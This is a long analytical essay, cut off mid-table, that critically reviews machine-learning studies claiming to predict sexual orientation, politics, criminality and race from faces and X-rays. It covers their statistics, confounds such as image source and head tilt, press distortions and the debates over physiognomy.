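Kosinski and Wang thought the advocacy groups had contradicted themselves, since a technology that cannot identify gay people could hardly help a regime persecute them. But the groups' two statements are compatible, because police can arrest people based on the output of a machine that doesn't work. Leuner reports a related argument from Todorov that even if algorithms cannot read character from faces, talk of the possibility may encourage repressive governments to try.

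Whether the model relies on bone structure or presentation matters in practice. Everyone in these datasets had told a dating site which sex they wanted to meet, but the people in most danger hide their sexuality, and may dress, pose and choose pictures to do so. A model that relies on jaws and noses should work on them too, but one that relies on glasses, lighting and makeup may fail on them, or pick out straight people who share the style. None of the three experiments measured how well the model works on people who hide their sexuality, so their scores are a poor guide to the risk that worried both sides most.

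The findings on presentation make the privacy problem harder for people who are open about their sexuality in some settings but not in others. Wang found that covering or blurring one's face, an obvious precaution, does not fully work because the rest of the picture also contains information. He concludes that individuals cannot protect themselves and that governments and companies must protect them. Kosinski and Wang, working from similar scores, expect even the best privacy laws to fail and put their hopes in tolerance.

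## Political views from photographs of faces

After the dispute over predicting sexual orientation from faces, Michal Kosinski worked on two studies that tried to predict political views the same way, and a team in Denmark and Sweden ran a third. Scholars objected again, but this time the loudest response came from conservative commentators who liked the results. They were mostly excited about a correlation of 0.11 between two computer estimates, one of a person's beauty and one of their political views.

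### A million profile pictures

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used one photograph each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had reported their own politics. About nine in ten came from a dating website and the rest from Facebook. As in the study of sexual orientation, he trained a simple model on the output of an existing face recognition network.

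Given one liberal and one conservative from the American dating sample, the model correctly identified which was which 72 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for Canadian daters, 70 for British ones and 73 for American Facebook users. All four figures are AUCs. Kosinski puts human accuracy at similar tasks at about 55 per cent. He left out centrists, libertarians and people who did not know where they stood, who made up about half of the dating site's users, so the task was easier than classifying the general public.

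Part of the model's accuracy comes from age, ethnicity and gender, which are all visible in a photograph. In America, older people, white people and men are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three traits, accuracy fell to 68 per cent for American and Canadian daters, 65 per cent for British daters and 71 per cent for Facebook users. The abstract gives a single figure of 69 per cent. Leuner's replication was weakened because most of its gay users came from separate websites. Kosinski avoided this problem because his liberals and conservatives used the same sites, and a model trained on American dating pictures still scored 71 per cent on Facebook pictures.

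Kosinski then measured some of the features people can change. In the Facebook sample, head pose alone predicted politics with 58 per cent accuracy and facial expression with 57, while facial hair and glasses barely beat chance. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look more surprised and less disgusted. Together, these features reached 59 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 for the full model. Kosinski inferred that the model used many other features, but he acknowledged that better measurements of pose, expression and grooming might explain the whole score. He wrote that the result "does not necessarily imply" that liberals and conservatives have innately different faces.

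This hardly mattered for his stated purpose, which was to warn about privacy. He argued that nobody can control their expression and head position in every picture. His employer, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), reported that he saw the finding as a wake-up call rather than a breakthrough.

### The same question without makeup

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, tried to remove differences in how people choose to present themselves in photographs. They photographed 591 volunteers, average age 22, at a private American university. The volunteers wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved, pinned back their hair and cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe showed no makeup. They sat upright, breathed out, relaxed their faces and looked into a camera at eye level.

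Each volunteer also answered five questions that placed them on a scale from liberal to conservative. The researchers subtracted the part of each score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict, and a model trained on the other volunteers' faces then predicted the rest. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the volunteers' answers, compared with 0.38 on the same measure for Kosinski's result from profile pictures. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lower because they had far fewer faces to train on and because they had removed most self-presentation, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Kosinski told the psychology news site PsyPost that much of the signal in social media pictures probably comes from self-presentation, expression and head position, which is close to what critics had said about his earlier work.

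The model also had some success outside the laboratory. When the researchers applied a version of it to official portraits of 3,401 politicians, its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 overall, 0.15 in the United States and Canada, and 0.08 in Britain. These correlations are small, but the test used different people and a different kind of picture, so the model is unlikely to have only memorised quirks of the 591 volunteers.

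The result for human judges is much less reliable than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.21, as good as the algorithm's, but this comes from averaging 11 people's ratings of each face, and only 145 faces had that many ratings. With one rater per face, the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and with 13 raters it was 0.02 again. Kosinski and colleagues reasonably attribute the drop after 11 raters to the dwindling number of faces, but the small number of faces also makes the peak at 11 unstable.

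### What a correlation of 0.22 says about one person

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship between the two quantities. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. Here the correlation was 0.22, and its square is 0.048, so the model accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the volunteers' politics.

For one person, the arithmetic is easiest in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Two formulas are enough:

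best guess = r × the model's score

typical error = √(1 − r²)

Suppose the model scores a volunteer's face one standard deviation more conservative than average, higher than about 84 per cent of the group. The best guess is that her politics are 0.22 standard deviations to the right of average. The typical error is 0.976 standard deviations, the same figure that Kosinski and colleagues measured, compared with 1 for guessing the average every time. If politics and scores roughly follow bell curves, her views could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.7 standard deviations left of average to 2.1 right of it. The chance that she is more conservative than the average volunteer is 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

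Even a volunteer who was more conservative than average may not have been conservative, because few in the group were. Of the 589 who gave a party affiliation, 341 were Democrats and 49 were Republicans. If those 49 were the most conservative people on the scale, the chance that the woman in the example is a Republican is about 12 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a volunteer picked at random.

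Kosinski and colleagues accept that their algorithm cannot determine what any one person believes. They compare it to job interviews, which predict job success with a correlation of about 0.20, to argue that effects of this size are respectable. They worry about its use on large populations, for instance to target political advertising. Using the scores to divide the volunteers into a liberal half and a conservative half would put about 57 in every 100 on the correct side. A campaign that sends millions of messages might pay for that accuracy. An employer would learn almost nothing about one applicant's politics from the scores, but might act on the guess anyway.

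### What the laboratory left in

The procedure removed cues from clothes, jewellery, makeup, beards, hairstyles, backgrounds and the choice of a flattering picture. It also seems to have removed cues from facial expression, since the emotion scores that software assigned to the portraits did not predict political views. Skin and eye colour did not predict them either.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that differences in head tilt remained. They point out that the model relied on the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw, which change most in a photograph when somebody tips their head forward. Kosinski and colleagues describe their heatmap a little differently, listing the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the groove above the lip as well as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth.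 But their average faces fit the critics' account, because the liberals had smaller chins and lower noses and lips, as they would if they had tipped their heads slightly forward.

The precautions against forward head tilt were weaker than the rest of the design. The researchers checked that both ears looked the same size and averaged each face with its mirror image, but these steps only address a head turned sideways. For forward tilt, they relied on the camera's height, a visual check of the chin and an instruction to hold the chin at a right angle to the body. They concede that head position may have played some part, but think it was small because its correlation with politics was only 0.10 in profile pictures, where nobody had controlled it. Tilt therefore probably can't explain the whole correlation of 0.22. But it could explain a good deal of the 0.14 correlation between politics and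 the size of the lower face, the only facial measurement they linked to politics.

Wiping the face doesn't undo all grooming, such as eyebrow plucking. The researchers also recorded ethnicity only as white or not white. They got similar results from white volunteers alone, but white people's families come from many places, and these groups may differ in both appearance and voting.

Kosinski and colleagues offer several explanations for how stable facial features could carry some of the signal. People may treat a child with a heavy jaw as dominant until the child becomes so. Genes, hormones or family circumstances may shape both faces and opinions. Habits such as smiling, drinking or dieting may leave marks on the face, although a group of 22-year-olds has had little time to acquire them. Only some of these explanations involve inborn traits, but in the public significance summary that the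 journal asks for, the researchers wrote of "inherent facial characteristics", which suggests the genetic explanation to readers.

### Danish candidates and a beauty score

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, wanted to know which parts of a picture reveal a person's ideology. Employers have admitted in surveys that they would discriminate by ideology, and the researchers hoped to help people protect themselves. They started with 5,230 photographs that candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections had supplied to the national broadcaster. They excluded local parties without a clear ideology, unusable pictures and 118 people who did not look European, because this group leaned heavily left and the model could easily have used their appearance to predict ideology. That left 3,288 pictures, though the article also gives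 the total as 3,323 and 3,233.

The researchers retrained their network separately for men and women, and it classified 61 per cent of each group correctly. The figure for men was 65 per cent before the researchers cropped out shirt collars, which a heatmap had shown the model was using. On members of the Danish parliament, the accuracy was 61 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men.

Unlike Kosinski's 72 per cent, the 61 per cent is the share of people classified correctly, so it depends on the proportions of left and right in the sample. In the PsyPost article *Scientists use deep learning algorithms to predict political ideology*, Hedrih (2023) noted that Rasmussen and colleagues did not report these proportions. If more than 61 per cent of the candidates belonged to one side, putting everyone on that side would have been more accurate than the network. The test set also held only about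 15 per cent of the photographs, fewer than 500, so the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower.

The famous result came from a second network, which the researchers trained on the white faces in a public collection of 5,500 faces that 60 people had rated for beauty. They then used it to score the candidates. Among the women, the beauty score had a correlation of 0.11 with how right-wing the first network predicted they were. Among the men, the correlation was not significant. Smiling had a slightly stronger correlation with predicted right-wing views, at 0.15 for women and 0.17 for men.

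A program rather than a person rated the beauty of these Danish women, and another program predicted their politics. The political predictions were wrong for 39 per cent of the women in the test. Women with higher beauty scores tended to get slightly more right-wing predictions. In a random pair, the woman with the higher beauty score would also have the more right-wing prediction about 54 times in 100. Rasmussen and colleagues reported no correlation between beauty and the party a woman actually stood for.

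The beauty scores were also imprecise. The network's typical error was about 0.64 points on a scale from 0 to 4, more than twice the spread of the scores among the female candidates. Although random errors would tend to hide a real link, a consistent error could create a false one. Rasmussen and colleagues note that people find smiling faces more attractive, and their first network tended to classify smiling women as right-wing, so smiling may explain part of the 0.11.

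### From a privacy warning to a beauty contest

Rasmussen and colleagues published their study at the end of March 2023 and opened their discussion by saying that they had confirmed a threat to privacy. They reported high attractiveness scores among women "the model identified as likely to be conservative". When Hedrih summarised the study on May 27, Hedrih left the model out of this finding and wrote that more attractive women were more likely to represent right-wing parties. Hedrih also gave the final sample as 4,647 photographs, which was the count before the last exclusions.

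In Evie, an American women's magazine, Dominique's *Attractive Women Were More Likely To Be "Right-Wing"* repeated both mistakes and told readers that physiognomy "may actually be legit after all". By late June the story had spread widely in the conservative press. The Daily Wire's *Conservative Women Are Prettier Than Liberals, According To AI* quoted the researchers' careful sentence in full, but its headline left out the caution, and the article mentioned privacy only well down the page. PJ Media's *Duh* (2023) opened with "I'm sure you already knew this, but now, science confirms it". OutKick's *Attractive Women Are More Likely To Be 'Right-Wing', Study Shows* quoted the comment "The science is settled" from Chaya Raichik, who runs the account Libs of TikTok.

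These writers could have made a better case from other research. Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara found that conservative politicians were better looking on average in the United States, Europe and Australia. The Swedish research institute IFN described their study in a notice, *Why Conservative Politicians May Be More Attractive Than Liberal Ones* (2017), and Rasmussen and colleagues called their own result credible partly because of that study. But politicians are an unusual sample, since voters and parties choose them. The psychologist Lönnqvist found that, among scholars, raters judged those on the left the most attractive. Times Higher Education reported this under an equally partisan headline, *Left-leaning academics are sexier, study suggests*. Lönnqvist thought that conservatives were not inherently better looking and that right-wing voters might reward looks more.

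People on the left mostly answered with ridicule. The blog post *How the radical right does science* (2023) mocked Evie's article and cited a media-rating site's low opinion of the magazine. The magazine's reputation was irrelevant to the article's error, which was in its description of the study, and the blogger repeated that description. When the laboratory study came out in 2024, Quartz ran an article mocking its finding about chins. In a forum, Eager Eagle and others discussed the article's line that someone with "a big fat face" might well be a Trump voter. With a correlation of 0.14, the size of a person's lower face is an even weaker predictor of their vote than the full model.

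Press coverage also distorted the privacy warning. PetaPixel's *Study Says AI Can Predict a Person's Political Views From a Selfie* (2024) quoted Kosinski on how much people reveal "by simply putting a picture out there". But the researchers had made the laboratory pictures as unlike selfies as they could, and on pictures people had chosen themselves, the same model reached a correlation of only 0.13.

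Writers were still offering new interpretations of these findings in 2026. Munthe (2026), in the online magazine UnHerd, accepts that attractive people lean right and attributes this to privilege, arguing that inequality bothers them less because others treat them well. A socialist could accept this explanation. Munthe also writes that the 2021 model reached 71 per cent accuracy using cues such as head pose and expression, but those cues and the others Kosinski measured reached only 59 per cent combined.

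### The claim that physiognomy is real

Some readers took the studies as vindication of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from faces. The American Spectator's *Physiognomy Is Real, and AI Is Here to Prove It* used the Danish result, as reported by Fox News, in an article about a dating app that matches people by their faces. *Deep Physiognomy*, a newsletter, cites Kosinski's work on both sexual orientation and politics as showing "underlying realities". McCarthy, in *Facial Recognition Programs Know Whether You're Liberal or Conservative*, goes straight to a claim about origins, writing that such discoveries "heap still more dirt on the grave of blank-slate theory", the idea that upbringing alone makes people what they are.

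Kosinski gave some encouragement to defenders of physiognomy, the practice of judging character from faces. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, he described physiognomy in his notes on the 2021 paper as a mixture of superstition and racist theory, but added that the lack of evidence for its claims "does not automatically mean that they are all wrong". He told ID Tech Wire, "Don't shoot the messenger", and said that his target was the "AI physiognomists" already in use. VentureBeat also reported criticism of the research. Alexander Todorov, who had helped write the reply to the first study, said that patterns in millions of self-posted photographs might have little to do with faces, and that the research could lend credibility to governments and companies that want such tools. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, agreed that the public needs warning about facial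 recognition but thought that studies like Kosinski's promote junk science.

The best argument that faces reveal political views is the laboratory study by Kosinski and colleagues, which removed most of the differences in grooming and camera angle that critics had blamed and still found a weak signal. People who dismiss the whole field as phrenology, as Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* does, can explain that signal only by taking up the detailed objections about head tilt.

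But physiognomy is people judging other people by their faces, and the same study tested how well people can do this for politics. A single rater looking at a single face did no better than chance. The test was imperfect, since the raters were online workers and some were probably inattentive, but it gives no support to the idea that people can see a stranger's politics in their face. The algorithm did better, but still left about 95 per cent of the variation unexplained.

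### Models that refuse to guess but agree to draw

Recent image generators raise a related problem because they can produce a face to match a stereotype. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh tested one image model from Google and one from OpenAI on 1,002 computer-generated faces. They asked each model to make every face look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White and also gay or straight, without adding flags or extra people. They did not test political views.

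Both models consistently refused requests to identify whether a person in a picture was gay, and they refused more than 90 per cent of requests to pick which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet Google's model fulfilled nearly every request to redraw a face as "gay" or "straight". OpenAI's model refused between 17 and 30 per cent of these requests, depending on the source of the faces, and refused "gay" requests more often than "straight" ones.

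The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83 to 88 per cent of the time, but close to chance when both batches came from the same kind of request. Cropping the pictures to the face made little difference. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers used only pictures with fairly neutral expressions, so exaggerated smiles and open mouths explained part of the earlier accuracy.

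The classifiers were detecting the models' stereotypes of how gay people look. These stereotypes made the drawn groups easier to separate than real gay and straight people have been from single dating photographs. The models also produced stereotyped text when the researchers showed them the redrawn pictures and asked for character sketches. They mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" faces and soccer more often for the "straight" ones.

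They got similar results when they asked for people with and without a criminal record. Both models agreed more than 97 per cent of the time, and classifiers could usually tell the two sets apart. Classifiers were about 97 per cent accurate with an early version of the request, but the researchers then noticed that the model was adding mugshot backgrounds and police placards, which were more obvious cues than the Danish shirt collars. They ran the main tests around the start of 2026 on models that are no longer the newest, though informal checks as late as August gave consistent results. Someone who asks an image generator for a typical conservative and a typical liberal may well get caricatures too.

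## Criminality from photographs of faces

The label "criminal" comes from the police and the courts, whereas people on a dating site state which sex they want to meet and volunteers in a laboratory can report their own politics. A classifier trained on the label "criminal" can at best learn whom the police arrested or the courts convicted. The classifiers in the best-known studies may not have learned even that, because the criminals' pictures came from one kind of source and everybody else's from another.

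### 1,856 identity photographs

In November 2016, Xiaolin Wu of McMaster University and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher then at Microsoft, called the paper "literal phrenology" in The Intercept's *Troubling study says artificial intelligence can predict who will be criminals* (2016). The article also mentioned a Belgian colonial programme in Rwanda that measured people's height and noses to sort them by ethnicity. Wu and Zhang replied in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) that they had expected machine learning to refute physiognomy, and had reported the opposite because that was what they found.

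The study used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with a beard or scars. A program collected the pictures of 1,126 "non-criminals" from the web, where organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had posted most of them. Of the 730 "criminal" pictures, Chinese police departments had published 330 to find wanted suspects, and one city's police supplied the rest in confidence. The paper describes all 730 men as convicted criminals, though some of the wanted suspects may never have stood trial.

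Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. The best of their four classifiers, a neural network, correctly classified 89.5 per cent of the men in pictures left out of its training, with an AUC of 0.95. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been 61 per cent accurate.

In the abstract, Wu and Zhang call their method "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers". A computer has no moods or grudges, but people decided which men to label criminals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who later co-wrote the reply to the study of sexual orientation, told Scientific American that the paper treats the justice system's decisions as the truth and then calls the result unbiased. If courts convict hard-faced men more readily, a classifier trained on convictions will learn to pick out hard faces, and it will score just as high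 as if it had detected criminality. Wu and Zhang conceded that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight on our part".

Wu and Zhang also said they had only wanted to know whether a machine could learn the first impressions people form of strangers. That account doesn't fit their experiment. To teach a machine first impressions, researchers train it on people's ratings of faces, as Alexander Todorov's laboratory at Princeton has done. Wu and Zhang used police records instead, and they presented the scores as evidence that computers can infer criminality from faces.

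Their reply is better on base rates. A journalist had suggested that a man flagged by the classifier had a nine in ten chance of breaking the law. Wu and Zhang assumed that 0.36 per cent of men are criminals and that the classifier flags 89 per cent of them, along with 7 per cent of everyone else:

precision = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39 per cent

Among 100,000 men, the classifier would flag about 320 criminals and nearly 7,000 others. Wu and Zhang cited this when they declared their "strong opposition" to any practical use. Andrews, Smart and Birhane, in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, find this reply hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of strong evidence. But the two are compatible, since a signal can be real and still be useless for screening a population. The larger problem is that the 89 per cent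 figure probably did not measure what Wu and Zhang thought it did.

### How a model can learn the source of a picture

Training rewards a network for using any feature that separates photographs labelled criminal from those labelled non-criminal. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A network could score 100 per cent on this dataset by learning only to tell the hat colours apart.

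The same thing happens less visibly when the criminals' pictures come from one archive and the other pictures from another. The archives differ in cameras, lighting, file format and purpose, so these differences correlate with the label. As with the hospital X-rays, a network that has only learned to recognise the archive passes a test on unseen pictures from the same two archives, and its weakness shows up only on pictures from elsewhere.

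In *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, published in the *Journal of Big Data* in 2020, Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy in distinguishing photographs of criminals from those of non-criminals. Their 5,000 criminals came from an American government archive of mugshots, and their 5,000 non-criminals from five collections used to test face recognition. Bowyer and colleagues list other differences between the two groups of pictures. The mugshots were printed photographs digitised with one model of Kodak camera, while the others were taken of live people with various cameras. The mugshots were stored in a file format that preserves all detail, and the others in a format that loses some. The mugshots were originally grey, whereas Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.

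Hashemi and Hall knew that the sources differed, but thought the effect "negligible in majority of cases". Bowyer and colleagues built a classifier to test how accurate one could be by relying on such differences. They used 1,721 mugshots from the same archive, as many faces from a public collection, and a simple method that records the direction of edges in small patches of the image. The classifier was right 95.9 per cent of the time on pictures left out of training. It then labelled as criminal 63 per cent of 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction.

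This shows that a score in the nineties is unremarkable when the pictures for each label come from a different source, and that one simple test on outside pictures can reveal the problem. Neither Hashemi and Hall nor Wu and Zhang had run such a test. It doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network, which used different non-criminal pictures, worked the same way.

Hashemi and Hall later agreed to retract their paper because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data, according to the journal's notice, *Retraction to: J Big Data (2020) 7:2*. The notice does not mention the archives, so it cannot be cited as proof that the result was false.

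The case against Wu and Zhang is harder to make because they anticipated some of it. They shuffled the labels at random, found that accuracy fell to 48 per cent, and concluded that only a real difference between the two groups could explain the original score. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the source of the photographs, so a classifier that had learned only the source would also have failed. The test therefore rules out memorisation but not the confound.

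Wu and Zhang's other check was stronger. They added visible noise to the pictures to drown out any traces of particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell from 89.5 to 77 per cent. Simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth started between 79 and 84 per cent and lost just two to six percentage points. Camera traces can't easily explain those results, but differences in expression could, because the corners of the mouth move. Wu and Zhang reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, which is roughly how a face differs when it isn't smiling. They answered this objection by saying that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles among the non-criminals, only somewhat more relaxed faces. That difference may be enough to explain the results. A man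 has more reason to look pleasant in a photograph for his law firm's website than in one for his identity card.

Critics also pointed to clothes, since the non-criminals in the sample pictures wear white collars and the criminals do not. Wu and Zhang replied that the classifiers were given only the cropped faces, which seems a fair answer, though Andrews and colleagues repeated the objection in 2024. Wu and Zhang also volunteered the more damaging point that they could not control for social class, which the collars had reminded them of, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could.

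Studies of whether people can recognize criminals from photographs have had the same problem. In one from Cornell University, people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the criminals were in mugshots and the others were students photographed on campus. A later Cornell study took its pictures from a single source, and people still did slightly better than chance. There may be a weak signal, but it need not reflect criminality, because judges and juries also see defendants' faces, and looking guilty may make a conviction more likely.

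Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that nobody could ever build a working detector. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. No way of labelling the five makes sense unless he was born a criminal or his face changed at one of those moments. They add that the law varies, so a marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state and not in the next. These are good arguments against a criminal nature that shows in the face, but convictions could still be predictable from photographs, just as it is possible to predict which hospital took an X-ray. Convicted people could differ from others on average in poverty, injuries or age, and photographs might show some of those differences.

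### Harrisburg's press release

By May 6, 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania had announced software that could tell "if someone is a criminal" from a picture of their face. Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020) reproduces the press release, in which the university promised 80 per cent accuracy "with no racial bias" and said the software was meant to help law enforcement prevent crime. The researchers were two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian, and a doctoral student, Jonathan Korn, who had served in the New York police.

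Police officers already judge strangers by their looks, often in a hurry and sometimes with prejudice. Ashby wanted to give them a tool "less impacted by biases and emotional responses", as Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research* reported. Wu and Zhang had expressed a similar hope for machine learning in general.

The announcement came before the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd on May 25. On June 23, during the protests, a group of scholars calling itself the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter to Springer, which the university had named as the publisher of the forthcoming paper. According to Vice's *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime*, the letter asked Springer to withdraw the paper, condemn the use of such methods and promise not to publish similar studies. Early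 reports put the number of signatories at 1,000, and the BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* put it at 1,700.

Springer had already rejected the paper when the letter appeared on June 23. It told the BBC that the researchers had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer would publish, that the series editor decided on June 16 to reject it after peer review, and that the researchers learned of the decision on June 22. The letter therefore can't have caused the rejection, although it may have made a later attempt at publication harder. The university removed its press release at the researchers' request and said that they were updating the paper to address concerns.

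Because no paper was public, outsiders could not check where the pictures came from or what the 80 per cent measured. If the software flagged 80 per cent of criminals and cleared 80 per cent of everyone else, about one in 70 of the people it flagged would be a criminal, at the crime rate Wu and Zhang gave.

The boldest claim in the announcement was that the software had "no racial bias". This might have meant that it made as many errors for black people as for white people. The letter argues that this would settle little, because the records used to count the errors reflect whom police choose to arrest and how judges choose to sentence. Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, went further, saying that no such system could avoid racial bias because "criminal justice data is inherently racist". The press release claimed too much even if one rejects Beard's statement, because a high score against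 a biased record shows only that the model's predictions match that record.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about image sources. A classifier that tells scanned prints from digital photographs has learned nothing about policing, racist or otherwise, whereas one that has picked up patterns in police behavior has learned something real about the world, though not about who is dangerous. Critics who make both charges against the same model need to say how much of its score each explains.

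### The general case against reading character from faces

Cesare Lombroso, a late nineteenth-century Italian criminologist, taught that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Hashemi and Hall named him as a motivation for their work. According to Bowyer and colleagues, Lombroso's research was discredited because he lacked valid control groups, a problem similar to the one with the mugshots.

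Andrews and colleagues cite the second-century physician Galen, who complained that physiognomists would call a man with a hairy chest hot-tempered but "do not add the cause". Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, wanted to gather facts without any theory that might prejudice him, and Andrews and colleagues see the same claim to neutrality in talk of bias-free machine learning. They also point out that such theories helped to justify slavery and the forced sterilisation of more than 400,000 people in Nazi Germany.

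A new experiment can have a shameful history behind it and still be correct. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora (2026) notes that Galton and his follower Karl Pearson also developed regression and correlation to serve eugenics, and few people would give up correlation coefficients for that reason. The history is more useful as evidence of how often such claims have failed. Lowe argued that repeated failures justify doubt about the next biological explanation of inequality, and the same reasoning applies to claims that criminality can be read from faces.

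The central philosophical argument by Andrews and colleagues does not depend on history. They accept that these classifiers score well, even on held-out pictures. But they point out that any dataset contains patterns, some from the world and some from how people collected and labelled the data. Several causal explanations will fit each pattern, and a high score does not show which one is correct. Another study, by Kabir and colleagues, claimed 89.5 per cent accuracy at sorting faces into normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal. Andrews and colleagues suspect that its pictures came from web searches for those words. A search for criminals mostly returns mugshots, and a search for autism returns many people with Down syndrome, which is a different condition.

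These arguments are persuasive against claims about mechanism and origin. Andrews and colleagues are less convincing when they say that anyone who acts on a model's output has in effect accepted a causal explanation. A sailor can reef the sails when the barometer drops without thinking that barometers cause storms. But the sailor does need the pattern to hold at sea as it did on land, and nobody has shown that the patterns found in photographs of faces carry over to new settings.

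Andrews and colleagues end with advice on better research practice, while Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, call for abolishing physiognomic AI. They ask American lawmakers to declare such systems unfair and deceptive under consumer law, and to prohibit them through privacy and civil rights law. They reject lesser measures such as consent forms or human review, arguing that supervision would not make phrenology with calipers acceptable.

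That comparison is effective, but Stark and Hutson exaggerate when they describe the technology as no better than a random number generator and say that critics have debunked the findings on sexual orientation and politics. The replications don't support this. Their definition is also very broad, covering software that infers "body composition" or "protected class status" from physical characteristics. Read literally, it includes a medical program that estimates body fat. They could make their moral argument without the exaggeration or the broad definition, because they hold that ranking people by their bodies is wrong even when the ranking is accurate.

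Stark (2023) has since offered a different argument in *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences*, based on the historian Carlo Ginzburg's distinction between empirical science, which relies on repeatable measurement, and conjectural science, which infers hidden truths from small clues, as a detective does. Stark argues that machine learning applied to people automates conjecture and falsely presents it as measurement, and that some systems should therefore never be built. But Ginzburg's conjectural sciences include medicine and history, so the label alone isn't enough to decide which systems to give up.

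In 2026 da Hora objected to a step that comes before any guess about character. A face recognition system crops and straightens a face, then compresses it into a few hundred numbers, 512 in her example, which institutions treat as the person's identity. She argues that the harm lies in this substitution and that greater accuracy can't fix it. In a case that partly illustrates her point, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a picture of a man stealing watches. But her argument applies as much to ordinary face matching as to a criminality detector, so it gives no reason to think the detector's predictions are false.

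### Banning a product and banning a question

Kosinski defended his studies of faces as warnings about tools that work. With criminality, the greater danger is that a police force will buy a tool that doesn't work. Andrews and colleagues mention a product marketed to defence contractors as able to detect "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing". A paper like Hashemi and Hall's, which reports 97 per cent accuracy, helps to sell such products, so this defence is weak in their case.

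The case for publication is much stronger for critics of this research. Bowyer and colleagues had to train a criminality classifier to show how such classifiers fail. Scientific American also quoted the suggestion that researchers could use Wu and Zhang's data and tools to study how appearance biases the justice system. A publisher that refused all "similar studies", as the Coalition asked, would need some way to allow such work.

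Laws against selling a product don't raise that difficulty. Stark and Hutson note that American towns and states once used such laws against phrenology, and that Azusa, California, has an ordinance against practising it for a fee. These laws stop the business but leave scholars free to study skulls. A similar law would suit the face-reading apps now on sale. When a writer for McGill University tried one, the result described the writer as "a bear" and linked a broad jaw to long-term commitment.

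Refusing to publish a paper also doesn't tell anybody what was wrong with it. Springer gave no scientific reasons in public for rejecting the Harrisburg paper, so anyone who believes that a working tool was suppressed for political reasons has nothing to read that would change their mind. Open refutation is slow, though, because someone can train a bad classifier in an afternoon, and showing what is wrong with it takes far longer.

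Bowyer and colleagues suggest that journals reject any paper whose labels coincide completely with the sources of its images, whatever the subject. This rule would have stopped both Hashemi and Hall's paper and Wu and Zhang's without anyone having to decide whether the question was permissible. Researchers who still believed that faces reveal criminality could test the idea on identical twins, one with a criminal record and one without, or on pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

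## Race from medical images

Radiologists seldom know a patient's race when they read an X-ray, and most believe nobody could tell it from the image. In July 2021, a team led by Judy Gichoya of Emory University released a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, reporting that ordinary classifiers could identify race from such images with AUCs of up to 0.99. Unlike the studies of criminality, this one included tests on images from other sources, and the models did nearly as well on them. Some commentators cited the result as evidence that race is biologically real. Others, including scientists who do this kind of research, answered that race has no biological basis and that AI absorbs society's biases. Later work has traced part of the signal to body fat and to how hospitals take the images.

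### Nine collections of scans

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2022, used nine collections of scans labelled with patients' self-reported race. The classifiers labelled patients as Black, white or Asian from chest X-rays, and as Black or white from all other scans. The researchers excluded Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that label in different ways, and groups such as Native Americans because there were too few of them.

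The researchers took standard networks that others had trained on everyday photographs and retrained them on the labelled scans. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

| Type of image | Patients used for training and first test | AUC on unseen patients from the same source | AUC on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
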